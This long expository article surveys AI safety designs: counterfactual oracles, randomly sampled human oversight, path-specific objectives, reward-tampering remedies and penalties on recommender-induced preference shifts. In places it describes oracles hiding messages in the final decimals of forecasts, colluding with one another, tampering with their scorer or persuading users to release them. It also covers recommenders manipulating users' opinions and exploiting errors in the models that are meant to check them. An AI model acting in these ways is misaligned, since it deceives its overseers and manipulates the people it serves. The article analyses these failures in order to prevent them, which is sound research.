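Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was hidden, each company earned a fixed profit, ranging from 0 to 25. When the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 earned 7.8 if the public forecast was 6.

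The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not. More training wouldn't have helped, because the network had correctly learned what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts. This left its public forecasts too low by 30% of the fixed profit. For the company in the example, a forecast of 10.5 would have remained true after publication.

The gap matters more with warnings. Suppose a bank run is 60% likely if nobody warns the regulator. If she saw that figure, she would lend the bank money, which would cut the chance to 5%. The oracle answers 60%, which is useful if she understands it as the chance of a run without a warning. It would badly mislead her if she took it as the chance she now faces, and she has to estimate the effect of her loan herself. The oracle's public record would also look worst in the cases where its warnings helped most,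 because the runs it warned about would rarely happen.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which help them prevent what is predicted. An answer that stayed true after they read it would be less useful for this purpose. The paper also describes a variant where erasures happen only inside the system's planning model.

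Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual oracles altogether. Someone who asks a question knows she will read the answer, so an answer that assumes she won't "describes the wrong world". In his view, people consult oracles in order to be influenced, and the danger is letting the system choose among several self-confirming answers. He proposes that it report a set of values instead. The result must fall inside the set whichever part of it people act on, and the system must report the smallest such set, so it has no choice about what to report.

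For the simplified bank, the smallest set contains only 10%, which is also the counterfactual oracle's answer. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every self-confirming forecast, so it would report 90% as well. For the company that earns 6 on its own, the answer would be a range from 6 to 10.5, if investors respond to a range as they would to some figure within it. That range covers what the company would earn with or without a forecast. But to work it out, the system must estimate how people would respond to each possible answer, which a counterfactual oracle never has to do.

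### Which questions fit

The automatic scorer needs an outcome it can look up, so questions about share prices and election results are suitable. A question about whether a medical treatment works is suitable only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Otherwise the answer can't be scored, and Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the unread answers. A request for advice or an essay has no outcome to look up, so a human judge would have to read the answer, which would expose her to its influence again.

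The answers can be long, though. The oracle can forecast many quantities at once and earn the sum of the scores, or it can give the most likely outcome and its probability.

When an answer is hidden, someone also has to wait for the outcome without it. That is easy for a forecast of next week's sales but hard for a decision that can't be postponed. The hidden episodes also show what happens when someone asks and gets no reply, which may differ from what happens when nobody asks. For example, a regulator who expects a forecast about a bank and doesn't get one may look harder at the bank.

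### Reviewing a random sample of decisions

Christiano had applied the same random draw to human judgment. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines an autonomous system, such as an asset trader, that makes decisions too quickly for anyone to check them all. For each decision, there is perhaps a 0.001% chance that the system consults a person. Whether or not it does, it predicts what she would say if consulted and uses that prediction to decide. At that rate, she reviews about one decision in 100,000 and can spend hours on each one she reviews.

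The reviewer's judgment replaces $F$, so the method can cover questions that have no outcome to look up. But the coin alone doesn't protect her from influence. Christiano allows her feedback to arrive long after the decision, and by then the action may have changed her mind or the facts in front of her. Any sampled decision that could do this would have to wait for her review before taking effect. The system could also mislead her if it wrote the material she reviews.

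In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that any decision may become training data, depending on a random draw made after the system has decided. If the system can't predict the draw, the decisions people check can't differ noticeably from those they don't, so good behaviour on the first implies good behaviour on the second. This holds on average but gives little assurance about rare disasters. If one decision in a million is catastrophic and people review one in 100,000, they will review a catastrophic decision about once in every 100 billion decisions.

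Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates Armstrong and O'Rourke's design with a form of supervised learning, which means learning from examples labelled with the right answers. An "erasure" is the selection of an episode as a training example. The label has to come from a process that the oracle's answer can't affect, though people may look at the question. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, agreed that a plain predictor could do the same job without a reward function.

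Training on past data alone would be easier. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes doing this with a system called Scientist AI, which would learn from a fixed dataset and never from the effects of its own deployed answers. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that historical training data in general contains no cases in which the system's prediction affected the outcome. A system that predicts what will happen after people read its answer and one that ignores its own influence would therefore fit such data equally well. Random erasure supplies examples that distinguish the two, because the scored answers have no influence even though the system's answers normally do.

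### How often to hide an answer

Any erasure probability above zero leads to the same best answer, so in theory it can be tiny, but a lower probability gives the oracle fewer scored examples to learn from. If developers hide 1% of answers, 10,000 questions yield 100 scored examples. Hiding half would yield 5,000, but half of the users would get no answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the training as expensive and slow even apart from this tradeoff.

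A low rate also means that people read many answers from an oracle that has learned little. In the comments on Michaël Trazzi's post *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant worried that an untrained oracle might happen to produce a message that persuades its users to release it. Another replied that the odds of this are infinitesimal and that nothing in training makes such a message more likely. That reply is more convincing for a system that starts with random strings than for one that has already learned from human writing.

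The same discussion noted that if read answers get a reward of zero and the learning algorithm treats those zeros as information about the answers, they can outweigh the real scores. The problem is worse when the score is negative squared error, because a read answer then gets the same score as a perfect forecast. Skipping the update for read answers avoids both problems. Developers could also train the oracle on past data first and use hidden answers only to keep it up to date, which would require far fewer hidden answers.

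### Several oracles and repeated questions

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if another oracle answers the same question in public. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle on the bank and hide a random 1% of its forecasts, and the second oracle forecasts a 90% chance of a run. In 99% of the episodes that train the first oracle, the public has read the second one's forecast, and the chance of a run is 90%. The first oracle's best answer is then about 89%, although its own forecast influenced nobody. If both oracles had started at 10%, they would have stayed there.

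Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices. Each oracle correctly predicts a world that contains the other's forecast, and the pair can settle only on a self-confirming forecast. The companies could use one random draw to decide whether to hide both forecasts of an event. Without a shared draw, both forecasts in the bank example stay hidden only once in 10,000 questions.

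One company can create this problem by itself if its users still want an answer after an erasure and ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle's best answer would become $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1]$, which includes the effects of the second oracle's answer, instead of $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1, E_2]$. The rule is hard to enforce, since users can rephrase a question or split it into parts, and answers to related questions can reveal much of the erased answer.

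Two oracles might also cooperate deliberately. When people read the first oracle's answer and the second's stays hidden, the first gets no score, so it loses nothing by giving an answer that makes the second's forecast come true. The second could do the same for the first on other occasions. Each could put its message in the last decimal places of a forecast, with almost no loss of accuracy. But each oracle would have to expect the other to reciprocate, and training each one on its own hidden answers doesn't directly reward it for helping the other.

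A single oracle could raise its own later scores in the same way if its training rewarded success across episodes. A commenter on Dai's post named Ofer described how this could happen by accident. Suppose the training algorithm replaces a model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails an episode, and otherwise leaves them alone. The algorithm bases each decision on a single episode, but the models that last are those that make their future episodes succeed. Christiano replied that most algorithms in common use roughly optimize the score within each episode. He knew of no mechanical test for this, and suggested asking whether an algorithm would be more likely to produce a system that acts to raise its later rewards.

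### If the scorer fails or an answer leaks

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the automatic scorer is a physical machine, which the oracle might tamper with. Dai, who had written that tampering couldn't happen if the scorer only compared two stored numbers, partly changed his mind. Christiano answered that gradient descent, the standard training method, wouldn't optimize for tampering, because it moves the answer towards the recorded outcome and treats that outcome as fixed. A system might still tamper for reasons that its training never rewarded, but Christiano regarded this as a separate problem.

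Hidden answers might also reach people through a careless employee or a stolen file. Suppose a hidden forecast leaks with probability $\lambda$, and a leaked forecast has the same effect as a printed one. In the simplified bank example, the expected error of forecasting 90% falls from 0.73 to $0.73 - 0.64\lambda$. The error of forecasting 10% stays at 0.09, so 10% remains the better forecast unless every hidden answer leaks. A forecast that manipulates people only when it leaks must then score well enough to offset its larger error when it stays hidden.

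Small distortions are harder to rule out. Near the truth, the score lost to a forecasting error grows with the square of the error, while the score gained by influencing readers grows in proportion to it. Any leak rate above zero therefore makes some distortion worthwhile. With the smooth curve of Oesterheld and colleagues, and a 10% chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast, a leak rate of 10% moves the best-scoring forecast from 10% to about 8.5%. Messages hidden in the final decimals are a greater danger, because they lower the score so little that even a rare leak could make them worthwhile. These calculations assume a fixed leak rate, an assumption that fails if some answers are more likely to leak than others.

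### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every scored answer but restricts what the answers can contain. The oracle chooses from a list of answers its developers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange. It is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it by giving a single name. Every answer provides training data, and people can judge the results themselves. For example, they could fund the research project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project did.

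The short list doesn't prevent self-confirming answers. If the bank's oracle can answer only "run" or "no run", each answer is right 90% of the time once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The bank question fails this test because "no run" is the better answer if the oracle doesn't answer, but the two are equally good if it does.

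Combining short answers into a long one can also be unsafe. Suppose developers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But if they can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message, and both could gain from its effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept such splitting only when people can check and reward each part before asking for the next.

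## Path-specific objectives: leaving the effect on the user out of the score

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. A recommender system can't learn this way, because a post that nobody sees gets no clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose letting people see and respond to everything the system does, but leaving one of its effects out of the score. A recommender would then be scored on the clicks a post would get if it didn't change the reader's opinions.

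### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are delicate because there may be no ethical ranking of beliefs for a recommender to promote, and even if one existed, people might not trust the recommender's designers to write it down. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as with an asset price that a trading system could manipulate. A reward can also be unenforceable when the delicate variable is the reward function itself, because a modified version may no longer penalize the modification.

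A recommender scored only on clicks can gain clicks by changing users' opinions, even if its reward formula leaves opinions out. Its designers therefore have to change how the score counts clicks gained this way.

### The path-specific score

The causal graph has the same shape as the personal assistant's. The post $a$ that the system shows affects the number of clicks $U$ directly, because some posts are more interesting than others, and also through the reader's opinion $Z$.

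Let $\bar a$ be a default post and $Z_a$ the opinion the reader would hold after seeing post $a$. The total effect of showing $a$ instead of the default is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] - \mathbb{E}[U(\bar a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

A *path-specific effect*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001, counts only what travels along chosen paths. Along the direct arrow it is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})] - \mathbb{E}[U(\bar a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

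Here the reader sees post $a$ but holds the opinion they would have had under the default. The last term is the same for every candidate post, so the system only has to maximize $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$. Farquhar and colleagues call the distribution of $Z_{\bar a}$ the *natural distribution* of the delicate variable. The test for an instrumental control incentive makes the same swap to detect the incentive. A path-specific objective trains the system on the swapped score, which removes the incentive to control opinions because no path leads from the action to $Z_{\bar a}$.

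In an invented example, a recommender can show a gardening post, which is the default, or a political post, and is scored by the number of clicks in the rest of the visit. The gardening post brings 5 clicks from any reader. The political post brings 3 from a moderate reader and 8 from a partisan one. Of the readers shown the gardening post, 20% are partisan afterward, compared with 80% of those shown the political post.

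| Post | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 5 | 5 |
| Political | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 |

Ordinary training favours the political post because it gets 7 clicks and the gardening post gets 5. But the political post gets 3 of its clicks only by changing readers' opinions. Without those 3 clicks, the gardening post scores higher, 5 to 4.

This result depends on the default. If a share $q$ of readers would be partisan under the default, the political post scores $3 + 5q$, which beats the gardening post once $q$ exceeds 40%. A default that picks one of the two posts at random would leave half the readers partisan, so the system would show the political post. If the default already pushes readers in some direction, that push becomes part of the natural distribution.

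### The procedure

Real systems act many times, and the delicate variable keeps changing between actions. The full procedure is as follows.

1. The developers draw a causal graph and mark the delicate variables.
2. They choose a default action for the present step and a default policy for later steps.
3. They forecast the delicate variables under these defaults. The forecast must not depend on anything the system's present action affects, or the incentive would return.
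4. For each candidate action, they simulate what follows with the delicate variables set to the forecast, and add up the rewards. Later actions in the simulation come from the policy the system currently expects to follow.
5. Training favours the action with the highest total. The system carries it out in the real world, where people's opinions respond as they normally would.

The most principled way to forecast opinions is to simulate how they would evolve under a policy the developers trust. If the developers can't do that, they can use a rule for how opinions usually drift or, if opinions change slowly, hold them at a recorded value.

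Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit this scheme. In decoupled approval, the delicate variable is the mechanism that produces ratings, and the default action is a second action sampled from the system's own policy. They also warn that the usual convergence guarantees require a default that doesn't depend on the current policy, but the default in decoupled approval does. Its Q-learning version failed without a correction because the policy changed during training.

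The score in step 4 is hard to measure because no real reader has seen the political post but holds the opinions that the gardening post would have left. Developers can still work it out from experiments for a single step, but generally not for several. Suppose a post changes how long readers stay, and a longer stay brings both more clicks and more change of opinion. Developers would need the actual length of stay to calculate the clicks and the default length to calculate the opinions, but no experiment can give one reader both. In a simulator, they can rerun the same simulated reader with a different post. Farquhar and colleagues accept that approximations will sometimes be inaccurate outside simulators, but point out that even an inaccurate forecast removes the incentive, provided the present action can't affect it.

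The measurement is even harder in language models. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses path-specific effects to audit models that play simulated users. A persona may change the answers it is meant to change, and any effect by another route counts as forbidden. The paper uses rougher proxies and doesn't claim to measure the path-specific effect itself, because the relevant variables are hidden inside the model and the necessary assumptions can't be tested there. Where a persona should make no difference, the audit can measure the total effect, because all of it is forbidden. A recommender's developers can't do this, because its legitimate and illegitimate effects both lead to clicks.

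### Judging the future by today's reward function

An earlier version of the idea concerned systems that can change their own reward function, either by editing the program or by influencing the people who update it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a remedy they call *current-reward-function optimization* and trace it to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Write $\Theta_t$ for the settings of the reward function at time $t$. A standard agent choosing an action at time $k$ tries to maximize

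$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

and can raise this total by changing the later settings. A current-reward-function agent instead maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

It scores every future situation $S_t$ using the current settings, so a plan that rewrites the reward function gets no reward from the new version. In the 2022 paper's terms, the reward function is a delicate variable held at its present value.

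Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the function. The agent can also reach two switches that set the rewards directly. A standard agent switches both rewards to positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

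A current-reward-function agent's behavior depends on how it plans. If it considers that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, a form of reward lock-in. If it plans as though its current reward function would determine all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid her or touch the switches, so it passes her, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

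The guarantee for the second kind of agent requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first condition suits a computer program better than a person, since a reader's opinions affect what she shares and whom she talks to. Farquhar and colleagues don't need the first condition, because their simulation uses the delicate variable's forecast value to calculate its effects on everything else.

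### Two demonstrations

Farquhar and colleagues first tested path-specific objectives in a toy problem. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable.

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as though he will stay where he is, which makes the short way worth nothing, so it takes the long way and earns 1. It takes the short way if he is already in the river. A second score, not used in training, subtracted 11 points for pushing him in. On that score, the standard agent got −1 and the path-specific agent got 1. When 10% of the path-specific agent's actions were random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took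 the short way, averaging 0.9.

The second test used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on a recommendation return more often, and by assumption all users become more interested in whatever they see. Small neural networks learn to predict which articles users will click. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. By default, this process gradually brings in predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable.

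The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and changed the score that decides which networks survive. They tried three versions of the natural distribution. The first held preferences at their original values, the second used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Users' loyalty changed about as fast as before. The researchers intended this because they considered it fair to build loyalty through good service.

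Users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed users the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves networks between groups of users, at first slowed learning, which also slowed the drift. Later it made the networks more accurate, and the drift increased.

### No incentive to influence, but still an influence

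A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing people's opinions but doesn't penalize changing them. In the example with two posts, suppose that the political post brings 6 clicks from moderate readers instead of 3. Its path-specific score rises to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, so it now beats the gardening post even without credit for changing opinions. The system shows it, and the share of partisan readers still rises from 20% to 80%. Because that rise doesn't affect the score, the system would have chosen the political post even if it led by only a hundredth of a click. Penalizing the shift directly would give the system an incentive to avoid it.

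Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people can think critically and already face influence from many directions. But they add that this could fail if the content that most interests a user, given her present views, is also the content that radicalizes her.

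Experiments can't prove that a variable is stable, because they can't cover every ordinary behaviour that might harm it, though one bad example is enough to prove it unstable. The recommender simulation was designed to be unstable, so it provides little evidence about how stable real preferences are. It does show that the stability requirement matters, since a system can cause drift just by predicting well.

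### When the system can't separate the variables

Someone also has to decide which variables are delicate, and any they miss remain open to manipulation. A recommender that holds opinions fixed but not moods can still gain clicks by making readers anxious. Marking too many variables is also a problem. If a news service treats all beliefs as delicate, a post gets no credit for correcting a false one. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice a complicated ethical decision, and add that causal graphs of real settings are hard to draw and psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

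Even a correctly chosen variable can be too closely tied to others. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a mobile game that picks an opponent for each new player and profits when the player buys expensive weapons. The opponent is stronger than the player and carries either a longsword or an equally good but more expensive mace. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it. The designers therefore treat the player's ranking of weapons as delicate and hold it at its original value.

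However, a player who faces the mace also learns how maces work. To score this match, the system must predict what someone would buy if he had learned about maces but still ranked the two weapons as equal. Its data include no such player. He would buy the cheaper longsword if rankings drive purchases, but the mace if knowledge does. Both explanations fit all the data, and under the second, the system keeps promoting the mace even with the ranking held fixed. More data might include a few such players, but they would be unusual. If one were an artist who chooses weapons by their looks, the system would use his behaviour to plan for everyone.

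*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) contains the original proposal for recommenders. One of the researchers behind it agreed, in the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. The team had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because the system could learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. Another commenter showed that the designers could hold the player's knowledge fixed too. But each variable held fixed leaves the system less able to choose well, and he noted that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to weaken it.

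The way developers build the user model can also bring the incentive back. Carey and colleagues' recommender chooses posts by the clicks it predicts from a model of the reader's original opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly train such models on past clicks, which include the effects of changed opinions. In the example with two posts, the political post would average 7 clicks in the records. A model that predicts clicks from the post and the reader's prior opinions would learn that figure, and the system would show the political post. The causal influence diagram is the same whether or not the predictions include these effects, and *Discovering Agents* argues that this casts doubt on inferring incentives from such diagrams. It acknowledges that the designers probably meant a different procedure, which Farquhar and colleagues later set out.

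Carey and colleagues suggested training the model on data from users who each saw only one post, or assuming that posts don't affect one another. The same commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post thought that the restriction to such users would discard much of the useful data and that the assumption was false in practice. He added that a site with few clicks from each user has to pool users into groups, which makes it harder to tell their original opinions from their influenced ones.

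### Serving a user who may no longer exist

If developers score posts using the opinions they recorded on a reader's first day, the system keeps choosing posts to suit those opinions, even if hers have since changed for reasons unrelated to the system. A forecast of her opinions under a trusted policy can account for outside events, but it still leaves out every change the system caused.

Everitt and colleagues found a drawback of this approach in their work on reward tampering. One of their designs uses the reward function that people would have produced if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. Such a system may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy. Suppose an assistant sends an embarrassing email and its user complains. Under the safe policy, the assistant would not have sent the email and she would not have complained, so her complaint may not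 change how the assistant judges its actions.

Developers can instead restart the forecast from the present at every step, as the ice-cream agent does when it finds the person already in the river. The system then serves people as they are now, but each change it causes becomes part of the starting point for the next forecast. In the version of the example where the political post wins on its own appeal, 80% of readers are partisan after the first round. If the gardening post would not change those opinions, the political post's path-specific score in the next round is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6, up from 6.4. The system never had an incentive to make readers partisan, but now that the political post has done so, the system has a stronger reason to show it to them again.

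## Penalties on estimated shifts in what users want

A path-specific objective does not score changes in the user's preferences, so the system has no reason to avoid causing them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead penalize the system for such changes. Before deployment, they predict how a recommender would shift its users' preferences, compare the predicted shifts with shifts the developers trust, and train the recommender to stay close to the trusted ones. Developers could also use the predictions alone to compare two finished recommenders before deploying either.

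### Predicting how users would change

At each step $t$ the recommender shows a *slate* $s_t$, which is a list of items, and the user picks one item $x_t$. Her preferences $u_t$ and the item $x_t$ are both lists of numbers of the same length. The value she gets from the item, which the paper calls engagement, is

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^{\top} x_t$$

This multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so the total is high when the item matches her tastes. The developers can see only slates and choices, so they have to infer the preferences from those.

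1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences.
2. A formula called the *choice model* turns those preferences and a new slate into a probability for each item. The developers have to supply this formula.
3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the ones users actually made.
4. To try out a new recommender, the developers let it pick a slate, draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add both to the user's history, and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of her preferences.

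If earlier recommenders have already changed a user, forecasting from her current preferences isn't enough. A second network infers her initial preferences from her later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The penalty depends on these estimates because it compares the same user's preferences under two recommenders, and she has used only one.

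### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust and treat any shift far from these as suspect, instead of trying to define a bad change.

One candidate is to assume no change and compare the user's preferences with her initial ones, $u_0$. They call this very crude, since people often change their minds without being manipulated.

The other candidate is the *natural preference shift*. Ideally, this is how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the content there is. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substitute her preferences under a recommender that picks slates at random, written $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. A random feed still affects her, but no system chooses the effect.

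### The distance and the objective

The distance between the preferences a recommender produces and a safe shift is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the recommender's policy, $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks from the slates it shows, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what she wants after using the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what she would have wanted under the safe shift. The distance is large when she enjoys her picks much more than she would have enjoyed the same picks under the safe shift.

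In the paper's experiment, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposites. Suppose a user starts at 130° and a random feed would have taken her to 80°, but the recommender has moved her to 270°, where she picks an item at 270°. The item scores 1 under her current preferences, −0.77 under her initial ones and −0.98 under those the random feed would have produced. The distances for this step are the gaps between the first score and the other two, 1.77 and 1.98.

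The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Each distance already contains the engagement term. If the weights add up to less than 1, collecting terms and rescaling gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[V_t^{\text{now}} + w_1 V_t^{\text{start}} + w_2 V_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

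where each $V_t$ is the value of the item she picked under $\pi$, judged by her present preferences ($V_t^{\text{now}}$), her initial ones ($V_t^{\text{start}}$) or her random-feed ones ($V_t^{\text{rnd}}$). The new weights are $w_i = \nu_i/(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)$. The experiment sets both to 1, which corresponds to original weights of one third each.

The "penalty" amounts to adding up the ratings that three versions of the same person give each item. In the example, the total is −0.75. If the recommender had left her at 105° and she had picked an item at 105°, the total would be 2.81.

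Under this formula, the recommender still gains from changing her whenever her present self's rating rises by more than the other two fall, so the formula outweighs the incentive to influence her in some cases but does not remove it. The distance also misses changes that don't affect how she rates the items she picks. If a recommender shows only cooking videos and she loses all interest in the news, the distance can stay at zero.

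### The simulated experiment

Nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They adapted a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and others in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. Each simulated user expects future feeds to look like an exaggerated version of the latest one, and tends to adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy.

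The users started around 130°. Carroll and colleagues made users near 80° and 270° choose more consistently than others, most of all near 270°. Consistent users reliably pick what suits them, which raises engagement, so a recommender that plans ahead can gain by moving everyone to 270°. The researchers built in this incentive on purpose and say that not every real setting will have it.

The dataset for the user model had 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, with a quarter held back for validation. In half the histories, the recommender chose among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed the random feed 80% of the time.

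In the first tests, the researchers used the true preference dynamics for both training and scoring. The table shows totals averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Rated by current preferences | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
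| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users' preferences into one small region of the circle, far from where they began. The myopic recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

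Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company might not accept. The penalized recommenders were trained on the sum in the last column, so their gain there shows only that a recommender can learn to satisfy the penalty. Whether a higher sum is better for the user depends on how much one trusts the two safe shifts.

The penalty also worked better with a long horizon (16.05) than with a myopic one (12.90). A recommender has to look ahead to avoid drift that builds up over several steps, so this design combines poorly with myopic training.

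A real developer wouldn't have the true dynamics, so the researchers trained another long-horizon recommender entirely on users simulated by the learned model, with the penalty computed from the model's estimates. It scored 15.52 under the true dynamics, almost as good as 16.05. To speed up training, the researchers gave their recommenders estimates of users' preferences, computed from the true dynamics, as input. In principle this doesn't change which policy is best, but a developer outside a simulation couldn't get these estimates.

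### The model is too kind to the worst recommender

Before deployment, a developer would also have to use the learned model to determine which recommenders are safe. The next table compares the model's estimate of the sum with the true value for four long-horizon recommenders.

| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true dynamics | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
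| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| Penalized, trained on true dynamics | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Penalized, trained in the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |

The model overrates the two recommenders that manipulate users and underrates the two that don't. It overrates the worst of the four the most.

The errors in the individual measures are more worrying than the error in their sum. For both unpenalized recommenders, the model gets the sign wrong on the random-feed measure, one of the two measures meant to catch manipulation. For the recommender trained on the true dynamics, the model estimates this measure at 2.05 when the true value is −1.09. It also underestimates current engagement by 1.91, which offsets part of that error in the total. For the recommender trained in the model, it estimates the random-feed measure at 1.48 when the true value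 is −1.83, and nearly all of the error is in this measure.

One likely reason is that the training data contained many random feeds but no data from the recommenders under test. The random-feed measure also relies on estimating how users would have developed under a different recommender, and the researchers found that their network did this somewhat less well than its other tasks.

The model preserves the most important part of the ranking, placing both penalized recommenders well above both unpenalized ones. But the two penalized recommenders swap places, so Carroll and colleagues are not quite right that the relative ordering stays the same. The model ranks the one that trained inside it slightly higher. That difference is small and harmless here, but it is in the direction one would expect if training had begun to fit the model's mistakes.

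### How a stronger optimizer could exploit the errors

A recommender trained in the learned model maximizes the estimated score, which is the true score plus the model's error:

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

If the search covers only a few policies, the one with the highest estimate will probably be good, because true scores differ by more than the errors do. The more policies a search covers, the more likely it is to find one with a mediocre true score and an enormous error. Training does not distinguish between a higher true score and a larger error, so it increases whichever is easier to increase.

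This is made worse because the recommender benefits from errors that understate a shift. Moving users to 270° raises their engagement, and only the estimated penalty discourages it. If the model detects only part of a shift, the penalty covers only that part. The recommender would therefore learn to prefer the kinds of influence that the model misses, much as the agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper in small movements. Gradual influence is an obvious candidate, because a model trained on ten-step histories has no data on what a feed does to someone over a year.

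The margin in this experiment was comfortable. For recommenders trained on the true dynamics, the penalized one was 5.96 points ahead under the model's estimates, so a manipulative policy would have needed roughly that much extra error in its favor to overtake it. But the true lead was 9.72 points, so the model's errors had already removed more than a third of the margin before any recommender was optimized against it. That optimization was also limited, since the recommender chose from six slate types and each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop. A commercial recommender chooses among millions of items and has far more computing power.

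Experiments with language models show this kind of failure, though they involve simulated users who set tasks, not preference shifts. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent's reward from the simulated user it trains with keeps rising while its real competence at the task falls. Making the simulated user's replies more varied reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) explains that simulated users often agree with a model's errors, so an agent can learn to win their approval without doing the task. It proposes training the simulator to behave more like real people.

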